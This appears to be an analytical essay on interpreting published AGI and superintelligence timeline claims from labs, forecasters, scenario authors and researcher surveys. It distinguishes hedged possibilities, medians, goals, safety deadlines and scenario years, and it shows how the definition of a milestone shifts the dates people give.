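The "extremity effect" described by Juanchich et al. is another reason not to treat a "could" date as the middle of somebody's forecast. When asked to complete a statement about what is possible, people tend to choose the lowest or highest value in the range they have seen. If forecasters do the same with dates, "AGI could arrive by 2027" may give the earliest year the speaker takes seriously, and their median could be ten years later. This research concerns outcomes in general, so applying it to arrival dates is a guess, but people commonly use phrases like "as soon as" this way.

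I would therefore record "could", "possible" and "plausible" as possibilities and never convert them into median dates. "Expect" can be read as a probability above 50%. "Will" expresses near certainty, even if the speaker is less sure.

### Anthropic's two wordings

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its post about the submission made a much stronger claim: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post credits this prediction to *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but overstates his forecast. As Ryan Greenblatt noted in a post for Redwood Research, Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and that "there are also ways it could take much longer".

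The two wordings also have different windows. Greenblatt takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, or the first half on a charitable reading. If "late 2026" means the last third of that year, the window in the post runs from 1 September 2026 to 30 April or 30 June 2027. The window in the submission starts on the same date but has no end date, because "as soon as" sets only the earliest date, so powerful AI arriving in 2035 would be consistent with it.

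The submission does give a latest date for powerful AI, in a sentence that people quote less often: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The presidential term ends on 20 January 2029. So Anthropic used a weak verb for 2027 and an unhedged "will" for a date up to two years later. The two claims are consistent. Greenblatt guesses that the second implies a probability of perhaps 80%, and he points out that someone could hold that view while giving powerful AI only a 25% chance of arriving by early 2027.

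Greenblatt found the same spread across Anthropic's other statements. Some, like "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, while others suggest a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. To judge the prediction, he assumed about 50%. That's a fair compromise, particularly since Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that something like the prediction was still the company's view. But the 50% is Greenblatt's assumption, so a comparison that relies on the submission alone has no median date for powerful AI, only an earliest date and a near-certain latest one.

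### "By 2027" and "by 2030"

"By 2030" is as ambiguous as "this decade", since it can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind's researchers called it plausible that exceptional AGI, the kind of AI they were preparing for, would exist by 2030. The latest date this allows is the end of 2029 or the end of 2030, the same as for OpenAI's "this decade", and the claim is about as weak. The two milestones are far apart, though, and Google DeepMind's researchers could consistently believe that superintelligence was decades away.

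*Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which could mean by the end of 2026 or by the end of 2027. It also said that we will have superintelligence by the end of the decade, a stronger claim that people tend to remember less. Neither Wark nor Kucharski asked people what probability "plausible" conveys. The nearest phrase in Kucharski's quiz is "realistic possibility", and people disagreed about it more than about any of the other 18 phrases. In Thimons's analysis, the middle 80% of answers ranged from 25% to 80%. According to Kucharski, British intelligence officially defines the phrase as a 40–50% chance.

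Aschenbrenner commits more firmly to the later date, since he says superintelligence "will" arrive by the end of the decade. This also commits him to AGI by then, because superintelligence can't come before AGI on any usual definition, but not to AGI by 2027.

### Phrases that slide

A relative phrase such as "in five years" refers to a later date each time someone repeats it. On 1 January 2024, it means 1 January 2029. If the same person says it again two years later, it means 1 January 2031, so they have delayed their forecast by two years. To keep their original forecast, they would have to say "in three years".

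Relative dates can also mislead when a journalist puts old and new statements side by side. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told WSJ Magazine that he thought AGI was two to three years away. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) adds that others "say similar things", and cites Amodei's projection that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. But Amodei said this at Davos in January 2025, so his window runs from January 2027 to January 2028. Hassabis's runs from October 2028 to October 2029, and the two don't overlap. The newspaper does warn that the definitions differ.

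Hassabis has changed his mind, though the size of the change depends on which earlier statement we start from. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner. Between the December statement and the October interview, the near end of his window moved from December 2030 to October 2028, and the far end moved from December 2035 to October 2029. This is a big revision, because the ten months that passed would only have shortened "five to ten years" to roughly "four to nine".

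The interview compares his new range with an estimate of three to five years from earlier in 2026. If he gave that estimate in January, it meant January 2029 to January 2031. In that case, the near end of his range has moved by only three months, and most of the apparent change from "three" to "two" comes from the passage of time. The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets give different earlier figures, so how his estimate has changed is in dispute.

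Reports of the interview also disagree about how strongly Hassabis spoke. Tom's Guide writes that he believes AGI "could arrive" within this time, the Free Press Journal writes that he "expects" it, and Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) writes that he predicts it. The first two directly quote "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", neither of which gives a date. The "by 2028" in the Tom's Guide headline is earlier than the range he gave or, if it means the end of 2028, leaves out most of that range.

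The test for the milestone also differs between reports. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether an AI could repeat Einstein's work. In the Free Press Journal's version, the AI gets everything known up to 1911 and has to derive general relativity, while in Exame's it gets everything known up to 1901 and has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. An AI might well pass one of these tests years before the other.

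Altman's statements from 2026 are harder to use because most lack either a date or a milestone. In July he claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The singularity usually means the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to predict or control, and there is no agreed test for it. On 30 November he wrote that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. "Soon" has no end date. A day later he said that by the end of 2027 "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). That remark gives a clear deadline but no milestone that anyone could check.

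Lockwood quotes a journalist whom Altman told that "by the end of the year" OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Without the date of the interview, the phrase could refer to any year. But Lockwood lists the newest predictions first and puts this one above those for 2025, so it presumably means by 31 December 2026. The milestone is also peculiar, because it depends on what Altman is willing to call AGI, and the system could stay inside the company. OpenAI's most precise date, March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, is a target.

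The table applies the four steps to the main statements. Where a phrase has two ordinary readings, both closing dates appear.

| Speaker and date | Phrase | Milestone | Window | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 July 2023 | "this decade" | Superintelligence | Closes end of 2029 or 2030 | Possibility ("could") |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | "by 2027" | AGI | Closes end of 2026 or 2027 | Possibility, stressed ("strikingly plausible") |
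| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | End of the decade | Superintelligence | Closes end of 2029 or 2030 | Near certainty ("will") |
| Altman, 23 September 2024 | "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | 16 March 2030 to 10 December 2032, or to 6 September 2035 | Possibility ("it is possible") |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Two to three years | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | Unclear (paraphrase) |
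| Anthropic, submission, 6 March 2025 | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI | Opens 1 September 2026, no closing date | Possibility ("could") |
| Anthropic, submission, 6 March 2025 | "during this Administration" | Powerful AI | Closes 20 January 2029 | Near certainty ("will") |
| Anthropic, post, March 2025 | "late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI | 1 September 2026 to 30 April or 30 June 2027 | Above 50% ("expect") |
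| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | "by 2030" | Exceptional AGI | Closes end of 2029 or 2030 | Possibility ("plausible") |
| Hassabis, December 2025 | Five to ten years | AGI (full range of human cognitive abilities) | December 2030 to December 2035 | Possibility ("could", in paraphrase) |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | AGI (full range of human cognitive abilities) | October 2028 to October 2029 | Unclear ("could" or "expects", depending on the report) |
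| Altman, 2026 | "by the end of the year" | An internal system he would call AGI | Closes 31 December 2026 | Near certainty ("would", in paraphrase) |
| Altman, 1 December 2026 | "the end of 2027" | None that anyone could check | Closes 31 December 2027 | Near certainty ("will") |

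## Forecasts, goals, deadlines and scenario years

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, as of January 2026, was December 2030. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040. Only Kokotajlo's date is a forecast. OpenAI's is a goal, and 2040 is the outcome of a policy that *AI 2040* recommends to governments.

People who publish dates usually have a forecast in mind, even if they never write it down. We can picture that forecast as a curve of cumulative probability that reaches 10% at the 10th percentile date and 50% at the median. Many published dates are points on such a curve, and knowing whether a date is a forecast, goal, deadline or scenario year helps us work out which point.

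| Kind of date | What the author means by it | Where it falls in the author's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | There is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived by now | 50th percentile |
| Modal year | No other single year is as likely | Often before the median |
| Safety deadline | Protection against the milestone has to be ready by now | An early percentile, which depends on how much risk the author accepts |
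| Company goal | The company is trying to reach the milestone by now | Anywhere, depending on how ambitious the company's goals are |
| Target for delay | Governments should hold the milestone back until now | Nowhere, unless the author expects governments to do it |
| Conditional forecast | This is the median (or mode) if some assumption holds | Before or after the overall median, depending on the assumption |

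### Safety deadlines

A team that wants a reliable way to control superintelligence before anyone builds it would be reckless to aim for the median date in its forecast, because superintelligence would then have an even chance of coming first. If the team will accept a 10% chance of being late, it has to finish by the 10th percentile of its forecast, regardless of the forecast's shape after that point.

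Two forecasters might both give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, while one has a median arrival year of 2032 and the other 2045. Both would set a deadline of 2028, so a reader couldn't tell from the deadlines that their medians are thirteen years apart.

Two people with identical forecasts can also set different deadlines. One may be more cautious, or may think a solution will take two years to build into working systems and so has to exist two years sooner. To infer a forecast from a deadline, we'd need to know the author's tolerance for risk and how long they think the preparations will take, and authors rarely publish either.

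In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. In the same announcement, it said superintelligence could arrive "this decade", which ends at least two and a half years after that date.

It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI expected superintelligence in 2027 or soon afterwards. To see how little the goal supports this, assume for simplicity that superintelligence, if it hadn't arrived yet, was equally likely to arrive in any year from July 2023 onwards. If OpenAI derived its four years from a probability *p* of being late, then

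*years from July 2023 to the median = 4 × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The results vary enormously:

| Accepted chance of being late | Implied median for superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2077 |
| 10% | 2049 |
| 25% | 2033 |
| 50% | 2027 |

A constant yearly chance is unrealistic. If the chance rises as AI improves, the first three medians are all earlier than the table shows. But the medians vary by fifty years depending on one unknown number, which is a good reason not to convert the goal into a median.

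Even this calculation treats the four years purely as a deadline, which they probably weren't. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it wasn't guaranteed to succeed, so it was also considering what a team could achieve. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the same four years, and a company might choose four years because its budget runs that long. We can safely infer only that OpenAI took seriously the possibility that superintelligence would arrive soon after mid-2027.

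Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never gave the team this computing power. That doesn't show that the company had come to expect superintelligence later, because it may have wanted the chips for something else or may never have based the four years on a forecast.

### Company goals

OpenAI set both the March 2028 goal and the superalignment deadline a few years ahead. The March 2028 goal is a date for the milestone itself, which OpenAI's researchers are trying to reach, while the superalignment team was trying to finish its work before a milestone arrived.

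Unlike an outside forecaster, OpenAI can influence whether its March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher turns out to be right. It can move staff and chips to the project if progress is slow. It also decides when to announce success, and its definition of an automated AI researcher is loose enough to give it a lot of discretion over what counts.

OpenAI's March 2028 goal could be early or late in its own forecast, depending on how the company sets goals. If it typically meets a third of its goals on time, the date is roughly its 33rd percentile. If it only announces goals it's almost sure to meet, the date could be its 90th percentile, and its median would be earlier. An ambitious goal seems more plausible for an unprecedented research project, because it can motivate staff and impress investors. But this is a guess about motives, and without a probability from OpenAI it would be wrong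 to enter March 2028 as a median.

The goal shows that OpenAI considers the milestone possible by then and worth organising its work around, but this is weaker than a statement such as Anthropic's "we expect".

### The year in a scenario's title

The year in which a scenario is set can differ from the year in which its authors expect the events to happen, though readers tend to assume they are the same. In *AI 2027*, the title year was the modal year, and AI Futures Project explained in a note added in November 2025 that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary of the group's later scenario, reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the authors finished *AI 2027*, and that the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the writing began.

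A careful reader could also reasonably take one sentence in the scenario to mean that 2027 itself was the median year. It describes AI improving, over the course of 2027, from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at everything, and says that this "represents roughly our median guess", though progress could be up to about five times slower or faster. The median presumably refers to the pace, so that this stretch would take about one year in the middle case and somewhere between ten weeks and five years overall.

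In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a correction after several newspapers and magazines reported that the group had delayed its forecast. AI Futures Project complained about these errors:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared the old modal year with the output of the group's new forecasting model. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
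- The same four papers presented the model's default output as Kokotajlo's prediction, when it actually used Lifland's estimates.

The group accepted some of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently.

Each error exaggerates how much the forecasts changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Starting from the modal year instead adds another year. Lifland's median moved by about three and a half years over the same period, from 2031 to January 2035. If a reader mistakes Kokotajlo's old median and Lifland's new one for the same person's forecasts, the change looks even larger, at six and a half years.

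By default, the website displayed the model's prediction with every input set to its median, which wasn't strictly a median prediction either. The median prediction comes from running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, and it can differ substantially. For example, if a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a median arrival date of 2030, setting both to their medians puts the milestone in 2030. But the chance that both have happened by then is only 50% × 50%, or 25%, so the true median is later.

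Lifland's own forecasts differed from the model's output under his settings. His median for TED-AI, the group's closest equivalent to AGI, was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model underestimated how quickly progress would speed up after AI took over coding. His median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. A reporter who quoted the website's dates as Lifland's forecast would therefore give a date too late for TED-AI and too early for the automated coder.

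Comparing even true medians is misleading if they date from different times. Around the end of 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2032. In November 2025, they were 2030 and 2035. Their medians were five years apart both times. But if we compare Kokotajlo's earlier median with Lifland's later one, the gap appears to be eight years, and three of those years reflect what both men learned in between.

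This problem also affects comparisons between plans. Anthropic's submission to the White House dates from March 2025, so the right figure for judging whether Anthropic disagreed with Kokotajlo is his median from that spring, 2028. The December 2030 figure reflects another ten months of news, and using it would mix the effect of that news with any disagreement.

Lifland also had to reconstruct some of the older figures from remarks about other things. Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast of 2028 comes from a sentence about the "intelligence explosion", his November 2020 forecast of 2030 from one about a "point of no return", and his November 2023 forecast of 2027 from an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo may think these events are close together, but a change of a few months in this series could easily come from a difference in what was being forecast rather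 than a change in his views.

### Dates in plans for delay

Plans that recommend slowing AI down often give two dates for the same milestone, one for when it would arrive if nothing changed and one for when the plan would allow it. Only the first is a prediction about the world as it is.

*AI 2040* is the clearest example, although accounts differ on what its default date of 2030 refers to. Hamamoto, describing ai-2040.com, writes that without intervention, AI research and development would be fully automated in 2030 and superintelligence could arrive around the same time. But when AI Futures Project announced the scenario, it dated superintelligence itself to "2030, to be precise", and Kokotajlo repeated this in August 2026 on a podcast from Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

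The group's own statements should take precedence, so 2030 is its default date for superintelligence. Hamamoto's description of the site can still be right, because the two milestones are close together. In *AI 2027*, one company automates its research and reaches superintelligence within a single year, and the group still expects a short interval if nobody slows down. On the podcast, Kokotajlo also defined superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. That is easier to meet than the group's written definition, which requires a wide margin. Automated AI research therefore belongs in 2030 too, or slightly before.

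Kokotajlo said that 2030 was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and that he himself expects superintelligence sooner. The group also wanted its scenarios to cover different possibilities, and it had already written one about 2027. The change from 2027 to 2030 therefore does not measure how far the group's forecast had moved. Both are default dates, but 2027 started as Kokotajlo's median and 2030 as Larsen's.

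The 2040 date comes from a different kind of reasoning. In its report on the plan, Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a call to delay superintelligence to 2040, which makes the year sound like a fixed point. Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, gives the reasoning behind the length of the delay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he speaks only for himself. He argues that a pause can't safely last more than a decade or two:

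- International agreements break down. The START nuclear treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Inspectors would fail to find about 1.5% of existing AI chips. The group calculates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion of its own.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous AI on equipment that a university might own, and inspections would no longer work.
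- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might prevent remain in place for as long as people wait.

There is also a minimum, which depends on how long it takes to learn to make superintelligence safe. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo said he wasn't sure a decade would be enough. He thought it probably wouldn't be if humans did the research alone, but that a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed.

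2040 is roughly what you get by adding a decade to 2030, and nobody involved is committed to the exact year. In the story, the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after governments hand them ultimate authority in 2040, but Alexander writes that this timing is "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AIs reported needing until 2100 to be sure, people should wait until 2100. Rodriguez and Cox also note that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved. A fair entry for the date would be "about 2040 or later, if governments adopt the plan".

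Five of the authors estimated the chance that something like Plan A will happen. Hamamoto reports that their answers ranged from 3% to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20%. The five authors considered a race at close to full speed more likely, at 25–50%. Someone who cites Plan A's 2040 date as the group's prediction is therefore citing an outcome that the group expects not to happen.

The scenario's earlier dates need the same care. AI matches top human experts in every field in 2035, but an international regime has by then been controlling the pace of AI development for five years, so that year isn't a forecast of when AGI would arrive without such controls. The five years between that milestone and superintelligence are also a deliberate pause, so they don't imply a forecast of slow takeoff.

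*AI 2040* gives a year, but *A Narrow Path* gives a length of time. Its first phase consists of laws and institutions that, if countries implement them correctly, "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". Counting from the plan's publication in 2024 gives 2044. It would make more sense to count from the day the measures take effect, since they can't prevent anything before then, and a ban that started in 2028 would last until 2048. Either date is the earliest at which the plan would permit superintelligence, not a forecast of when it will arrive.

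We can infer only very roughly when they expect superintelligence without a ban. Nobody would go to this much trouble to prevent something certain to be more than twenty years away, so they must see a serious risk of it arriving sooner. But, as with a safety deadline, either a 10% risk or a 90% risk could lead someone to support the ban, and the plan's length would be the same.

*Keep the Future Human* would stop development at an earlier milestone. Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI as well as superintelligence, so neither would arrive while his plan was working. Any arrival date drawn from his argument therefore applies to a world without the plan. Aguirre first posted the text in November 2023 and the fourth version is from March 2025, so a phrase such as "the next few years" could refer to periods that start sixteen months apart, depending on the version.

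Other plans give no date for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a halt that lasts until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. That condition could take five years to meet or a hundred. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't need a date because it argues that the leading AI powers already deter each other, since each could sabotage the others' projects today.

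The correct entry for a plan that gives no arrival date is "no date", even if one of its authors gave a date in an interview. The interview may show what one person believes, but it isn't part of the plan, and people can sign the same plan with very different forecasts. An organisation that wants a halt whatever the arrival date has little reason to make its members agree on one.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

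Since August 2026, AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The group admitted that it hadn't been clear about this before. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought about it much, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. It is therefore unclear whether Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians from April 2025 and January 2026 allow for slowdowns, and part of any difference from the newer forecasts could come from the clarification.

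How much does a condition matter? Let *c* be the chance that the assumption holds. If the milestone can't arrive by a given date when the assumption fails, then

*chance of arrival by that date = c × chance of arrival by that date if the assumption holds*

The overall median is the date at which the left-hand side equals 50%. This happens when the conditional chance reaches 50% ÷ *c*.

For instance, suppose that there is a 15% chance of a deal like Plan A, the highest figure Hamamoto reports, and that development otherwise goes at full speed. Then *c* is 85%, and the overall median is at about the 59th percentile of the full-speed forecast, which might be a year or two later than the full-speed median, depending on the shape of the curve. If a deal were 40% likely, the overall median would be at the 83rd percentile, which could be decades later. If a deal is more likely than not, we can't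 work out the overall median from the full-speed forecast.

Hamamoto reproduces Lifland's estimates of the time from an automated coder to AI capable of taking over, under different policies that start in early 2029. Lifland's median is about one year in a race, one and a half years with American regulation alone, and six years under Plan A. A forecaster can therefore give dates about five years apart by assuming a different policy, without changing his view of the technology.

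A less obvious condition is that the milestone arrives at all. Suppose a survey asks experts how likely AGI is before 2100, and then when it will arrive if it does arrive by then. The median answers (invented for this example) are 80% and 2050. Reporting only that the experts' median is 2050 omits the condition, and the median without it must be later.

The chance of AGI by 2050 is about 80% × 50%, or 40%. The overall median is near the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast, because 50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%.

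Converting this to a median year requires knowing how the forecast is distributed after 2050. If the remaining half of the conditional forecast were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the conditional probability would rise by one percentage point a year, and the overall median would be about 2062. If arrival is less likely in the later decades than in the earlier ones, as in most forecasts of this type, the median falls between 2050 and 2062.

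Unlike the calculation for a slowdown, this one doesn't need an extra assumption about what happens when the condition fails, because if AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, it can't have arrived by 2060. The formula would be exact for a single forecaster, but it's approximate for the panel because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two sets of answers and may come from different people.

A panel of three shows what can go wrong:

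| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median if it arrives by then | Percentile for overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2050 | 53rd |
| B | 80% | 2070 | 62.5th |
| C | 55% | 2045 | 91st |

The panel's medians are still 80% and 2050. But A's overall median is only slightly later than 2050, B's is in the 2070s, and C's could easily be in the 2080s. The middle of these three is B's, which is more than a decade later than the formula suggests. The approximation works much better if the experts most confident of AGI this century also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. Most experts probably think this way, but checking would require their individual answers.

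## How far a date moves when only the definition changes

When two plans give different years for AI's arrival, they usually reflect different opinions about AI as well as different milestones, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions. Forecasts of two milestones by the same group of people make this easier to judge. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has run surveys of this kind on AI researchers since 2016. Metaculus has something close to this in its two long-running questions about general AI.

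### One population, two milestones

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 survey of people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of the 18,459 with working email addresses. The researchers offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people with strong views wouldn't be especially likely to answer.

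The survey asked when AI would outperform people at everything, and defined this in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

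Respondents were randomly assigned either the task question, which received 1,714 usable answers, or the occupation question, which received 774. Random groups this large should have nearly the same average opinions about AI, so a big difference between their answers must come from the questions.

A second random split varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for the task question, because of an old mistake that the team kept for consistency). The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves, so the combined chance for 2040 is the mean of the individual chances for 2040. They had good reason to average probabilities instead of years,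 because some people had answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years, and a few such answers would dominate any average of years.

The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a difference of 69 years. The other surveys in the series gave similar results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which had 352 respondents from two conferences. The fourth ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

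| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, all occupations | Difference | Occupation wait ÷ task wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The last column divides the number of years from the survey to the occupation date by the number of years to the task date. The difference in years has shrunk since 2022 because both dates are closer, but the ratio has risen slightly, so the definition matters about as much as it did before.

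The two dates can also move independently. Between 2016 and 2022, the task date moved one year earlier while the occupation date moved 28 years later. Someone who followed only one question would have concluded either that researchers' views had hardly changed or that they had become far more sceptical.

The size of the effect also depends on the percentile. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recomputed other points with AI Impacts' method and got 2031 for tasks and 2051 for occupations at a 20% chance, and 2110 and 2843 at an 80% chance. A safety team that works from an early percentile would therefore make a much smaller error by choosing the wrong question than a reader who compares medians.

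### Why nearly the same event got two dates

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation of labor should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers' combined answers put it decades later. Separate groups gave the two dates, so individual researchers may not have held inconsistent views.

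Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the difference. They do suggest some possible causes.

One is a condition. Only the task question asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Perhaps the people who dated occupations were allowing for wars and collapses. We can test this idea roughly, if we treat the two milestones as the same event. By 2051 the task forecast is above 50%, while the occupation forecast is only at 20% in Adamczewski's figures. Let *c* be the chance that no disruption happens. Then

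*20% ≥ c × 50%, so c ≤ 40%*

For the condition to explain all of the difference, researchers would need to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption that severe. Some may well see one, but it's hard to believe that the average respondent does, so the condition probably explains only part of the difference.

The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before dating full automation of labor, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to go, so they reached the main question with a hard case in mind. Someone who reads "every task" without this preparation may picture typical tasks and forget the awkward ones. But AI Impacts didn't ask about full automation of labor without these earlier questions, so their effect is unknown.

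In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents might also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs respondents named as the last to be automated don't fit this very well, because the largest category was computing and mathematics, followed by science, with healthcare only third. The preprint also suggests that respondents might have dated the adoption of AI in workplaces, despite the instruction to ignore it. Adoption could add a good deal of time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that at least ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that does half of them. Ten years is still far less than the 69-year gap between the survey's dates for tasks and occupations.

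Another part of the survey gives some support to the task date. Respondents estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median projection of 19 years, which is closer to the direct answer for tasks (24 years) than to the one for occupations (93 years). The projection ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time, so it can't settle which answer is better.

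If respondents understood both questions to describe the same event, the whole 69-year gap comes from wording. If they took "occupations" to include public acceptance or the slow replacement of staff, part of the gap reflects a real difference in meaning, even though the question explicitly excluded both. In either case, a careful reader of the two definitions would have predicted little or no gap. Comparing definitions can show which milestone has to come first, but it is a poor way to predict the dates people will give.

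The word "every" means that a single task or job that machines can't do is enough to delay either milestone. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey, also used a milder definition. It required machines to be collectively better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A respondent who can't imagine a machine working as a midwife could still give that milestone an early date.

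### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus asks about "weakly general AI" and about the "first general AI system". In each case a single system has to pass all of the tests:

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large multiple-choice exam |
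| Programming | – | 90% of interview-level problems right at the first attempt |
| Play or handiwork | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from instructions |

In July 2026 the medians were August 2028 and October 2032, just over four years apart. The first date was about two years away and the second about six, so the second wait was three times as long as the first. That ratio isn't much smaller than the 3.9 and 4.1 from the AI Impacts surveys, although the gap in years is far smaller.

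This time, most of the difference probably comes from what the tests require. Only the harder question needs a capable robot, because the system has to build a model car. But the easier question's date also depends partly on a rule that the system must reach its SAT score with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A model trained on a large part of the web has very likely seen more than that, so it could fail even if it were excellent at mathematics.

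Despite the milestones' names, a system could meet the harder one without meeting the easier one. It might hold a two-hour conversation, write programs and build the car, yet never have learned an Atari game from the screen within the time allowed. Forecasters expect the harder milestone to arrive later because its tests are harder on the whole. They are surely right, but the definitions don't guarantee that order.

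For the same reason, the two medians can move separately. A setback in robotics would delay the model car task but not the Atari game. Training a general model on Montezuma's Revenge might bring forward only the easier date. If the easier median had stayed the same while the harder one moved from November 2031 to June 2033, the gap between them would have changed by 19 months with both definitions unchanged.

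Metaculus's comparison isolates the effect of the definition less well than the one from AI Impacts, because Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and the groups answering the two questions only partly overlap. But anyone can look at both questions side by side and notice if their dates are in the wrong order.

### Definitions against forecasters

A definition that shifts everybody's date by 50 years would matter little if people already disagreed by 500. To compare the two effects, we need the individual answers. Adamczewski published a summary of them for the 2023 survey. These are the numbers of years until a 50% chance, from the respondents who gave years and not probabilities:

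| Milestone | 15th percentile of respondents | Median respondent | 85th percentile of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| All occupations | 20 | 70 | 200 |

Switching from one definition to the other moves the median answer by 50 years. Early and late respondents using the same definition differ by 43 years on the task question and 180 years on the occupation question. Disagreement between respondents is therefore about as large as the effect of the definition for tasks, and much larger for occupations.

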